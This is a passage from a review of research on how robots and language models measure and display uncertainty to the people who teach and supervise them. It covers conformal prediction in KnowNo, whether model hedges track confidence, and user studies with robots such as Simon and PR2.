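or 15 percentage points. Ten answers are far too few for a real test. A robot that was truly right 60 per cent of the time would still get two or fewer out of five about a third of the time.

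Suppose a second robot also gets seven of the ten dishes right, but states "70 per cent" for every dish. Its calibration error is zero, but a teacher can't use its stated confidence to tell which three dishes are in the wrong place.

The second robot lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The second robot scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The first robot's seven right answers and three wrong ones form 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in six, so the score is (15 + 3)/21, or 0.86. The first robot's owner can find all three mistakes by checking the five dishes marked 60 per cent.

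Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. Someone with enough checked answers can find that a robot is right only 40 per cent of the time when it says "60 per cent", and relabel those answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, made this kind of adjustment for the model GPT-4o on two sets of maths problems and one of medical exam questions. For a confidence measure based on repeated answers, first crudely rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average calibration error fell from 0.67 to 0.05. Relabelling doesn't improve discrimination, because it never puts a less confident answer above a more confident one. If a robot is equally confident about the mug and the plates, relabelling will give both the same new figure.

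### KnowNo and conformal prediction

KnowNo, the robot planner that Ren and colleagues built, does not need a well-calibrated model. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any measure of confidence into a list of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The method works as follows:

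1. The designers choose a success rate, such as 85 per cent, and collect scenarios like those the robot will meet. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. In each scenario the language model proposes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. A person marks the correct one.
3. The program gives each scenario a score, 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct option.
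4. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st. Call this score q.
5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks for help.

If q is 0.8, an option needs a probability of at least 20 per cent to stay on the list. The kitchen robot would put away a plate with a 97 per cent chance of belonging in one cupboard. It would ask "Hook or cupboard?" about the mug. With eight equally probable places for the bowl, the four places the robot proposed would get about 12.5 per cent each and drop off the list. Only "an option not listed here" would remain, with about 50 per cent. The robot cannot carry that out, so it would have to ask its owner where the bowl goes, without suggesting a place.

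The method works because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. The score therefore has at least an 85 per cent chance of being no higher than q, in which case the correct option is on the list. Ren and colleagues set a slightly stricter threshold so that the rate would hold, with 99 per cent probability, for the particular 400 scenarios they had collected. For a task with several steps, the program scores the whole sequence by the step in which the correct option had the lowest probability.

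When KnowNo uses a worse language model, it asks for help more often but does not make more mistakes. In scenarios from an office kitchen, it chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time whether it used Google's PaLM-2L or GPT-3.5. It needed help in 67 per cent of cases with PaLM-2L and in 86 per cent with GPT-3.5, which tended to pick the options labelled D and E.

A robot may need to ask for help very often. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target of correct plans in 75 per cent of trials. It achieved 76 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when it never asked, but it needed help in 92 per cent of trials.

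### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over scenarios. A robot that met its 85 per cent target could be right about every plate and wrong about every mug, as long as mugs made up no more than 15 per cent of the cases. If the model was confident about the mugs, the robot might never ask about them. So when the robot doesn't ask about a particular dish, a teacher can't assume there is an 85 per cent chance that the dish is in the right place.

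The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot has an accurate description of the scene, its movements succeed and the person answers correctly. In the office kitchen, the physical robot had a correct plan 87 per cent of the time but completed the task only 76 per cent of the time.

The hardest condition for a robot learner to meet is that new scenarios resemble the old ones. The condition fails if the owner buys different crockery or moves house. It can also fail when the robot learns, because each lesson changes the probabilities the model assigns, while q still reflects the model before the lesson. Labelling 400 single-step scenarios took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half, which is too long for an owner to repeat after every correction.

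Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) dealt with this in *CoFineLLM* by recalculating the threshold at intervals during training, as the model changed. Their main aim was to reduce the number of questions. They trained a small language model, Gemma3-1B, to guide an agent around a simulated grid, and penalised it whenever a wrong action stayed on the list of possible actions beside the right one. At a 95 per cent target, the agent asked for help in 9.7 per cent of steps, compared with 12.7 per cent after ordinary training, and finished 50 per cent of missions without help, up from 41 per cent. Before any training, the model was so confident in wrong actions that all six possible actions stayed on the list at every step, and the agent always asked.

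Wang and colleagues also tested the trained model, with the old threshold, on 80 missions in a differently shaped grid with unfamiliar objects. The success rate with help was 98 per cent, still above the target. This is encouraging, but the theory did not guarantee it, and the four types of mission were the same as before. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) addresses changed surroundings with a form of conformal prediction meant to tolerate them. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that navigate by verbal directions, and *SAFE* (2025) is about detecting failures in models that turn images and instructions into movement.

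### Whether hedges track internal confidence

KnowNo gets its confidence from probabilities inside the model. A household robot that talks to its owner may instead rely on the confidence the model states in words, which recent tests give good reason to doubt.

A model's hedges could be informative even if it used them differently from people, as long as it used them consistently. If "perhaps" always went with 80 per cent internal confidence, an owner could learn that. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency. They told the models to hedge when uncertain. To measure internal confidence in each sentence of an answer, they collected further answers to the same question and had another model check how many contradicted the sentence. If four in ten did, the confidence was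 60 per cent. They then averaged these figures for each hedge.

The averages carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset, but less well to other datasets. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but that model's hedges hardly differed in internal confidence, with a typical spread of only 8 per cent of their average, which left little room for error.

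Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to another. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it did not fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. With most of these models, a listener can probably learn something from whether the model hedges, but not much from which hedge it uses.

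Internal confidence is not accuracy, so Tao and colleagues tested directly whether hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and converted each model's wording into a number with a small program trained on people's ratings of such phrases. The discrimination scores varied greatly with the model and the method:

| Model | Hedges by default | Hedges when told to hedge | Stated number | Repeated answers |
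|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not tested |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

GPT-5's default hedges were no better than chance, but its stated numbers were moderately useful. Claude Sonnet 4's numbers were useless, but an instruction to hedge made its wording highly informative. A designer therefore has to test the specific model and type of signal the robot will use. Their makers have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models in these two tests, so the scores may not hold for current models.

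Training can improve a model's hedges. Tao and colleagues measured how much ten answers from the small model Qwen3-8B agreed on each question, then trained it on sentences that expressed a matching degree of doubt. On a second set of questions, the discrimination score of its default hedges, which measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58.

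Ordinary training may discourage a model from expressing doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the software used to score a model's answers during training, which reflects human preferences, tends to score hedged statements below plain ones. The paper also describes a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time but hedged in only 7.5 per cent of its responses.

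The reliability of a model's stated confidence also depends on the social setting. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation or a citizen addressing a monarch. The models' calibration varied drastically between roles, with errors of up to 44 per cent. In roles that involved a strict hierarchy, the models almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Most of the models were small or older, but a robot that answers a parent and a child in different styles might still express different confidence about the same mug.

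### What people take the words to mean

Even a consistent speaker can mislead a listener who understands the words differently. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. People also take "possible" to mean something more probable when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia. Numbers avoid some of this vagueness, but they can make a rough guess look exact.

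Duan and colleagues combined earlier studies into a table of 115 phrases with people's average readings. They then worked out a second set of values for GPT-4o. A program adjusted the value of each phrase until the values best predicted which of the model's answers to a set of science questions, SciQ, were right. The two sets differ widely:

| Phrase | People's average reading | Value for GPT-4o |
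|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

People hear "very likely" as much stronger than "I think". In GPT-4o's answers, "I think" was the better sign that the answer was right.

The values for GPT-4o show how its phrases were associated with right and wrong answers, not any intended meaning. The order of the phrases is more informative than the numbers, which shouldn't be read as literal success rates. Read that way, they would imply that GPT-4o was wrong every time it used "likely", which is surely false. That value may rest on very few cases. The program may also have stretched the values to fill the scale, since the published ones run from exactly 0 to exactly 1.

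People's readings still have some use. Duan and colleagues applied them to two models' answers on several datasets, and the resulting scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the discrimination score was 0.41, so more confident wording tended to accompany wrong answers. Using values tailored to GPT-4o raised this score to about 0.6.

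Two examples from the model DeepSeek-V3.1 show that a model's stated confidence can fail to match the consistency of its answers. Asked how to bring on a sneeze, the model gave the same correct answer all five times, but when told to express uncertainty, it wrote that it was "not completely confident". On a medical question, its five answers conflicted, yet when told to express uncertainty, it gave a wrong answer and said it was "fairly confident".

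None of these tests involved a user who had to decide whether to accept an answer or correct it. Participants assigned numbers to phrases, but someone who reads "very likely" as 85 per cent may still check the cupboard, or may ignore the phrase altogether. Experiments with users are needed to find out how people act on such phrases.

The mismatch probably doesn't come from models misunderstanding the words. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), 94 people read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and estimated the probability the speaker had in mind. Ten models did the same task. Seven of them, including GPT-4o, matched the most common human readings better than individual people did on average. So GPT-4o can interpret "very likely" much as people do, but still use it for answers that are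 often wrong.

But the models' own beliefs affected how confident they judged a speaker to be. When a statement was about a checkable fact, the six best models rated the speaker's confidence 7 points lower on average if the statement was false than if it was true, a much larger gap than people showed. If a robot with the same tendency already expected the mug to go on the hook, it might take its owner's "probably the cupboard" as less confident than the owner intended, and so learn less from it.

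## Experiments in which people teach a robot that shows its uncertainty

Even if a robot measures its uncertainty reliably, displaying it doesn't help if the teacher misses or misreads the signal. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology began testing this in 2010 with Simon, a humanoid robot with ears that light up in different colours.

### Gestures that people misread

Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, asked nine people to teach a robot called Simon four pictures, each made of two paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a red triangle above a square of the same size. The 24 shapes on the table allowed 552 different pairs. The teacher laid out a pair and said "this is a house" or "this is not a house", or tested Simon by asking "is this a house?"

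Simon actually learned from these lessons. Its program listed every rule that fitted the examples so far, such as "red on top", and dropped the rules that a new example contradicted. Simon was unsure about a pair when the remaining rules gave different answers for it. It showed its uncertainty in two ways with seven of the nine people, and in neither way with the other two. After each lesson, it made a query by pointing at one of the two shapes, looking towards a group of other shapes and lighting up its ears in a colour. This meant something like "Can we put the small red circle here?" Simon also shrugged when a teacher tested it on a pair it was unsure about.

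Five of the seven people who saw Simon's signals misunderstood the pointing. One interpretation was that red ears meant anger. These five understood that Simon needed more examples, but not which ones. They spent 32 minutes teaching on average, and Simon reached 71 per cent accuracy. Simon reached 80 per cent in 25 minutes with the two people who saw no signals, and 94 per cent in 20 minutes with the two who understood the queries.

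With groups this small, the differences could easily be due to chance, and the two who understood the queries may have been better teachers. But the pilot suggests how a misread signal could be worse than none. Nearly 30 per cent of the examples from the five confused teachers gave Simon no new information, compared with 16 per cent from the two who saw no signals. Chao and colleagues suspect that people without signals realised they had to keep track of what they had covered, so they worked through the shapes systematically. The confused teachers seem to have relied on the robot to keep track. When it shrugged, they gave it another example more or less at random.

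### Four ways of asking

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) gave the robot Simon a voice so it could ask questions such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" Twenty-four people taught it in four modes. Simon never asked questions in the first mode and asked after every lesson in the second. In the third, it asked only when the teacher's last example had taught it nothing or when few useful examples remained, and in the fourth, only when the teacher said "Simon, do you have any questions?" Teachers were free to ignore the questions.

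Cakmak (2012), in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, gives the detailed results:

| | No questions | Question after every lesson | Robot decides when to ask | Teacher invites questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon's final accuracy | 78% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| People who taught the exact rule | 6 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Accuracy as estimated by the teacher | 88% | 95% | 94% | 91% |
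| Minutes spent teaching | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Enjoyment (7 = highest) | 4.92 | 5.46 | 5.46 | 6.04 |
| Control (1 = teacher, 7 = robot) | 2.50 | 4.46 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Share of questions answered | – | 79% | 69% | 66% |

Simon learned much more when it asked questions, and the teachers' estimates of its accuracy help to explain why. Without questions, people overestimated its accuracy by 10 percentage points, so many of them stopped too early. With questions, people could see where Simon had gaps but not when it had none left. They underestimated its accuracy by 4 to 6 points and kept teaching after it had learned the rule, which is probably why the time they spent did not fall significantly.

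The design of the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit. Everyone started with the mode without questions, so they had some practice by the time Simon began to ask. Each mode also always used the same picture, and some people found certain pictures harder to teach. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole increase from 6 exact rules to 20 or more, but the smaller differences between the three questioning modes are hard to interpret.

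People felt significantly less in control when Simon asked questions constantly than in any other mode. Some wrote that they felt unnecessary, lost track of what they were teaching or stopped thinking. They rated this mode the easiest, but it did not give them a significantly clearer picture of what Simon knew than the mode without questions, while the two modes with fewer questions did. Only the mode in which teachers invited questions was significantly more enjoyable than the mode without any. When people had to choose between the two modes with fewer questions, two thirds preferred to invite them. But four of the 24 failed to teach the exact rule in that mode, and some people commented that they had forgotten to ask Simon whether it had any questions.

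Cakmak and colleagues found that people answered a smaller share of Simon's questions when it asked fewer, the opposite of what they had expected. This was apparently because more of the questions were useless when the robot decided when to ask. Simon could ask to change only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask about a pair it already knew before it could reach a useful one. People answered 84 per cent of the useful questions in the constant mode and 87 per cent when the robot decided, but only 9 and 17 per cent of the useless ones. Some people had tested Simon on the pair it asked about and found that it already knew the answer.

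Ordinary teachers can therefore recognise a pointless question, and most won't answer it. If a kitchen robot asked where the plates go long after it had learned this, people might also answer fewer of its questions about the mug. Cakmak and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

### Showing the next move

When a robot makes a query, it reveals a gap in its knowledge and also chooses the next lesson. Simon's teachers could therefore have improved it just by doing what it asked, without understanding what it didn't know. Huang and colleagues separated these effects by letting the teacher choose the lessons. The robot only indicated where it expected the current object to go, as in their simulations.

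They recruited 87 people online to teach a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. After the teacher picked an object, the learner moved towards the bin it expected and declared its guess. The object then went into the correct bin, and the learner acknowledged any mistake. Everyone taught the task first without this feedback and then with it. The learner really updated its beliefs after each example, but it came in three versions, which led to quite different results:

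| Version of the learner | Effect of feedback on its learning | Effect of feedback on the teacher's estimate of what it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Started with no preference between rules | No difference | More accurate for both rules |
| Started out strongly favouring the nearest bin | Better | No significant improvement reported |
| Could not take shape into account | Worse | More accurate for the outer ring |

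Feedback improved the robot's learning only in the version that began with a mistaken belief. There, people noticed the robot's wrong guesses, so they gave it more examples from the outer ring. The effect on learning is less certain than the published significance test suggests, because the test treats more than 1,900 observations as independent even though they came from fewer than 90 people.

In the simulations, feedback helped teachers see when it was pointless to continue. Real people teaching the version that could not use shape eventually realised that continuing was pointless, but they gave significantly more examples with feedback than without it. They could see the learner failing on the outer ring and kept trying to help. The extra examples may have made its performance worse because, to a learner that could not use shape, they seemed to contradict each other about distance. A robot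 that shows its uncertainty may prolong useless teaching unless it can also show that more examples would not help.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether it helped to show the learner's confidence along with its guess. In one version, the learner moved more slowly when it was less confident, and in another it always moved at the same speed. Varying the speed made no significant difference to which examples people chose, how many they gave or how well the learner did. But teachers who saw the constant speed tended to overestimate how well the learner knew the rule for the outer ring. People could find a gap in the learner's knowledge from a wrong guess alone, and the varying speed may have helped them judge how large the gap was.

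In a second experiment, 17 students taught the same sorting task to a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms and a movable head. The PR2 looked at the bin where it expected the object to go, turning its head more slowly when it was less confident. Huang and colleagues did not explain what this meant. Nine students worked out that the robot's gaze was related to its beliefs about the rule. When they had this feedback, these nine gave more examples from the outer ring and their robot learned better. The other eight, who thought the robot was watching where the object came from or nodding to show that it had understood, showed no such gains.

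Almost nobody noticed that the speed of the robot's head varied. Hough and Schlangen's onlookers could read confidence from a robot's speed, but they were watching videos in order to rate it, while a teacher choosing the next object has other things to look at.

Comparing the nine people who understood the signal with the eight who did not has the same weakness as the comparison in Simon's pilot, because those who understood it may have been better teachers anyway. The evidence is somewhat stronger here, since each person also taught without feedback and could serve as their own comparison. But the session with feedback always came second, so practice may also have improved their teaching. A sentence of explanation beforehand might have helped the other eight, but no group received one.

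### Questions that also inform the teacher

Simon's queries were meant to gain as much information as possible, but such queries can give the teacher the wrong idea. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that is learning to put away dishes. It knows that it should stack them but not how high to carry them, so it shows its owner two motions and asks which is better. In one it carries the dishes low and stacks them, and in the other it carries them high and leaves them unstacked. The robot learns a lot about height from the owner's choice, but the owner may conclude that the robot hasn't learned to stack.

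The robot could instead show two motions that both end in a neat stack. This would reveal that the robot is unsure only about the height, but it might learn little from the owner's choice. If one motion starts low and ends high while the other starts high and ends low, the robot can't tell from the choice which height the owner prefers.

Habibian and colleagues therefore have the robot give each possible question Q a score and ask the one with the highest:

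score(Q) = I(θ; q | Q) + λ · b(z\*)

The first term, which ordinary active learning also uses, is how much the robot expects to learn about the person's preferences, θ, from their answer, q. In the second term, z\* summarises what the robot has learned and how sure it is, and b(z\*) is how strongly the person would believe that summary after seeing the question. λ is the weight given to informing the person. When it is zero, only the robot's own learning counts.

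To calculate b, the robot needs a model of how people interpret questions. Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect the motions in a question to match what the robot has learned:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−d²)

Here d is the distance between the averages and spreads of the motions shown and those the robot has learned. Suppose the robot has learned that dishes should land 0 units from the stack, with a spread of 0, and that the height should be about 0.5, with a spread of 0.3. If a question shows two motions, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, and both stack the dishes, it matches this exactly, so d² is 0. If the higher motion instead misses the stack by 1 unit, the average distance from the stack and its spread both become 0.5. Then d² = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and exp(−0.5) is about 0.61. In the model, a robot in this state is 61 per cent as likely to ask the second question as the first, so a person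 who sees the second question has reason to think that the robot is in some other state.

As teaching goes on, each answer leaves less to learn, so the first term shrinks towards zero and the questions increasingly serve to show the person what the robot knows. In simulations with 100 artificial users, a robot with λ = 1 learned as fast as one that chose questions only to gain information, and users understood it as well as they understood one that chose questions only to reveal what it knew. The robot that chose questions only to reveal what it knew learned no faster than one that asked at random.

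Online surveys supported the model of how people interpret questions. 50 people who watched videos of a robot arm could tell from sets of three questions whether it was unsure only about its height above the table or also about its distance from a ball. They did not teach the robot.

Habibian and colleagues then had ten people teach a real robot arm three tasks by answering its questions, once with questions chosen by the combined score and once with questions chosen only for information. People rated the robot's final behaviour about equally well in both conditions, which suggests that it learned no less from the combined questions. They also found those questions easier to answer and more revealing.

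A further study tested whether ten other people could tell what the robot had learned. The robot was learning which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and how far back to place it, but Habibian and colleagues had secretly prevented it from learning which cup. After twelve questions chosen only for information, people were unsure whether the robot had learned any of the three. After the combined questions, they recognised that it had learned the shelf and the distance but not the cup.

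In another task, the same ten people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready to work alone. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six of the combined questions, but when the robot chose questions only for information, they never felt confident enough to stop and answered all twelve. This is good evidence, though from few people, that well-chosen questions can also solve the problem Simon's teachers had of not knowing when to finish. The teachers benefited mainly from answering about six fewer questions, rather than from ending up with a more capable robot.

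### Signals that teachers can feel

People often teach a robot arm by guiding it through a task by hand. They need to watch what they are doing, so a screen is inconvenient. Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022), in *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, covered part of an arm with soft, inflatable plastic pouches. The air pressure in the pouches rose with the robot's uncertainty, from 1 pound per square inch when it was fully confident to 3 when it was completely uncertain. In a preliminary test, people could detect a difference in pressure of about 11 per cent on average.

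Ten people then taught a large industrial arm to clear objects from a table. The researchers had trained it on five expert demonstrations of each task, but had left out either the beginning or the end of the task. Each participant first guided the arm through the whole task to find where it was unsure, then demonstrated only that part again. They did this with the arm's uncertainty shown by pouches around the arm, by the same kind of pouches lying flat on the table, and by a percentage on a screen.

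People spent less time on the second demonstration with the wrapped pouches than with the flat pouches or the screen. They located the missing part better with the wrapped pouches than with the flat ones, but not significantly better than with the screen. When the researchers retrained the robot on these demonstrations, its uncertainty fell most in the wrapped condition. The robot therefore learned from the participants, but the published measure of improvement is the robot's own confidence. A test of how well it cleared the table would have been more convincing.

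In a later experiment, 12 people guided a smaller arm through a mock welding task. At different stages, the arm signalled them to watch its height, its angle or its distance from the edge of the table. The researchers compared a screen with two arrangements of pouches, one in which each part of the arm had pouches for a different signal and one in which every part carried all three signals side by side.

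In a separate test without a robot, people had identified signals more accurately when they were spread out (96 per cent against 93 per cent), but more slowly. During teaching, the spread-out signals were the least useful, because people had to let go of the arm and feel along it. Demonstrations improved significantly more when all three signals were within reach of one hand. They then improved about as much as with the screen, and people finished faster. Eight of the 12 people liked this arrangement best, four preferred the screen and nobody chose the spread-out pouches. Testing how well people read a signal on its own is evidently a poor way to predict how useful it will be while they are guiding the arm.

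This second robot learned nothing during the experiment. The researchers had set its prompts in advance and measured only the quality of the demonstrations. Everyone's only attempt without signals was their first, so practice may explain part of the later improvement. The table-clearing experiment had no condition without signals. The two experiments therefore provide better evidence about how to display uncertainty than about whether to display it.

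### Surprise as a signal

*Guide Me Through the Unexpected* (2025) tested a display of how far events departed from what the robot expected. The measure is based on the temporal-difference error, which many robots that learn by trial and error already calculate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the total reward the robot expects from its current situation, r is the reward it receives for its next action, and V(s′) is the total reward it expects from the next situation, reduced slightly by the factor γ because it lies in the future. A large δ, positive or negative, means that the outcome differed from the robot's prediction.

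Twelve people taught the robot with and without this display. Without it, they mostly gave demonstrations where the robot failed, while with it they concentrated on places where the robot's expectations were furthest off. The evidence about learning comes from a follow-up simulation of the two strategies, in which varied and widely spread demonstrations had a significant effect on how well the robot learned.

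Surprise can differ from both failure and uncertainty. Suppose a kitchen robot drops a glass bowl, receives no reward and expects none afterward. If it had expected a reward of 0.9 before the drop, δ is −0.9, and the display would draw its owner's attention to the bowl. If it has dropped the bowl so often that it expected no reward, δ is zero. An owner who relied only on a display of δ would then overlook the task the robot does worst. Showing the robot's failures alongside its surprise would avoid this.

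Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, examined what people want to teach a robot that does not display its uncertainty. They showed 34 people six videos of a simulated cleaning robot and a simulated arm pushing a box of medication, recorded at early, middle and late stages of training. After each video, they asked the viewers how they would help the robot learn. The robots had actually learned by trial and error, but the viewers could not influence them.

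Hilpert and colleagues used the 204 answers to build a framework called TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A trigger is something in the robot's behaviour that prompts the person to teach, such as a repeated mistake or a sudden improvement. An objective is what the person wants to change, a signal is how they would communicate it, and a strategy is their overall approach. The signals included praise and criticism, corrections, demonstrations and facts about the task. Some people chose to do nothing, for example to avoid disturbing a robot that was making progress.

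Every trigger in this framework is behaviour that the person can see. If a robot guesses where a bowl goes and puts it away smoothly, its owner has no reason to teach it until the bowl turns out to be in the wrong place. Revealing the guess could act as a trigger, although Hilpert and colleagues did not test this. Their results also suggest that a teacher may want to respond in ways the robot can't use. Several people wanted to give the cleaning robot a map or tell it where the vases were. Simon's teachers and Huang and colleagues' participants could give only examples, even if they saw clearly what was missing.

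### Whether teachers came to trust the robot

The experiments with Simon, the PR2, the question-asking arm and the inflatable pouches provide much less evidence about trust than about teaching, because none of them reports a score from a trust questionnaire. People rated Simon as more intelligent when it asked questions. Its average ratings were between 5.1 and 5.8 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 when it didn't ask any. But people can think a robot intelligent and still doubt its judgement. One participant could not be sure that Simon was asking for the right examples, and another who rated it highly for asking relevant questions might have had the same doubt.

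In the pilot, the one person who followed all of Simon's queries said that he trusted the robot more over time. When the queries stopped, he became sceptical and tested it repeatedly, although it had learned all four pictures perfectly. He had apparently taken the questions as a sign that learning was under control, and he did not infer from their absence that it was complete. The other person who understood the queries noticed that changing one shape at a time was inefficient, so he trusted Simon's choice of examples less. He sometimes wanted to "disobey" the robot and sometimes gave in out of pity. People who see how a robot learns can therefore notice its weaknesses as a learner as well as the gaps in its knowledge.

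Habibian and colleagues interpret people's willingness to let the robot work by itself as trust. It is more precisely reliance, and this reliance was appropriate in their experiment because the robot had learned the task by the time people stopped teaching. The researchers did not offer people the same choice with the robot that could never learn which cup to pick up. When asked, people recognised that it had not learned this, but the experiment does not show whether they would have kept it from working unsupervised.

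## Experiments on when people correct a machine, and what correcting does to trust

The people who taught Simon and the PR2 were giving lessons. The owner of a household robot will more often watch it work and step in when something is about to go wrong. Supervising a robot this way takes less effort than teaching it, but the robot then learns only when its owner decides to act. Researchers have studied what prompts people to correct a machine and, in separate experiments, how correcting it changes their opinion of it.

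### Supervising a good robot and a bad one

Engineers who program robots to learn from corrections usually assume that people can tell when the robot is about to make a mistake and step in only then. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 placements. The arm picked up coloured shapes and was supposed to put each one in the hole of the same colour. Participants could take hold of the arm at any time and guide it elsewhere.

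Without intervention, the arm would have succeeded in 75 per cent of placements for half of the participants and 25 per cent for the other half. In half of the failures it headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes. The arm moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path, legible motion exaggerated the path to reveal the target early, and illegible motion started towards holes other than the target. Each participant saw one combination of competence and motion, with ten people per combination.

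The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the full payment. The robot never indicated how sure it was, so people could judge it only by its record and the path of its arm.

Wang and colleagues expected trust to govern the corrections. People would trust the competent robot, so they would correct it late and miss some of its failures. They would distrust the incompetent robot and correct it when it was about to succeed. The reported results are the reverse:

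| | Robot that would succeed 25% of the time | Robot that would succeed 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Needed corrections that people withheld | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Good placements that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining when people stepped in (legible motion) | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Path remaining when people stepped in (predictable motion) | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Seconds before people stepped in (legible motion) | 14.8 | 13.6 |
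| Seconds before people stepped in (predictable motion) | 14.3 | 13.5 |

The difference in withheld corrections is large, at about 1.1 standard deviations, and the difference in needless corrections is about 0.6.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a robot that usually succeeds, so they step in at the first sign of trouble. With a robot that usually fails, they suggest, people wait until it is clearly about to fail again. This agrees with earlier research they cite, in which people who had been led to expect little of a robot were less disappointed by it. But Wang and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

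If they are right, a kitchen robot that often said it was guessing might lower its owner's expectations, and the owner might then wait longer before stepping in. The owner might equally watch the robot more closely. The experiment can't show which would happen, because its robot never said it was guessing.

### Two rates that do not fit together

The figures for withheld corrections have a problem. Wang and colleagues also report a "false omission rate", the share of failures among the placements that people left alone. They give it as 4.1 per cent for the incompetent robot and 7.1 per cent for the competent one.

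The incompetent robot was due to fail 48 times and succeed 16 times. If people withheld 11.3 per cent of the 48 needed corrections, they let about 5.4 failures pass. They can have left at most 16 good placements alone, so failures should make up at least about 25 per cent (5.4 of 21.4) of the placements they left alone. The reported figure is 4.1 per cent, and differences between participants can't explain a gap that large.

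The figures fit if the two labels were swapped. If people withheld 4.1 per cent of needed corrections from the incompetent robot, they let 2 failures pass and left 15.7 good placements alone. That gives a false omission rate of 11.1 per cent, close to the 11.3 in the table. If they withheld 7.1 per cent of 16 needed corrections from the competent robot, they let 1.1 failures pass and left 43.3 good placements alone. That gives 2.6 per cent, close to the 2.8 in the table. The total number of corrections also suggests a swap, since Wang and colleagues collected over 1,950, and the labels imply about 1,895 as printed and about 1,980 if swapped.

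With the labels exchanged, people missed a larger share of needed corrections when the robot was competent (7.1 against 4.1 per cent), as the researchers had first predicted. The figures for needless corrections may have a similar error. By these figures, nearly a quarter of all corrections to the competent robot were needless, compared with under 1 per cent for the incompetent one, yet Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in that share. The claim that people withhold corrections from a bad robot is therefore poor evidence for any theory about trust.

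The mix-up matters for robots that treat silence as approval. Wang and colleagues regard a missed correction as more harmful to such a robot than a needless one, and they advise engineers to be more wary of silence when the robot is highly competent. If the labels are exchanged, engineers should be more wary of silence when the robot is less competent. About 11 per cent of the placements that people left alone would have failed with the bad robot, compared with about 3 per cent with the good one, because the bad robot makes many more mistakes that its supervisor can overlook.

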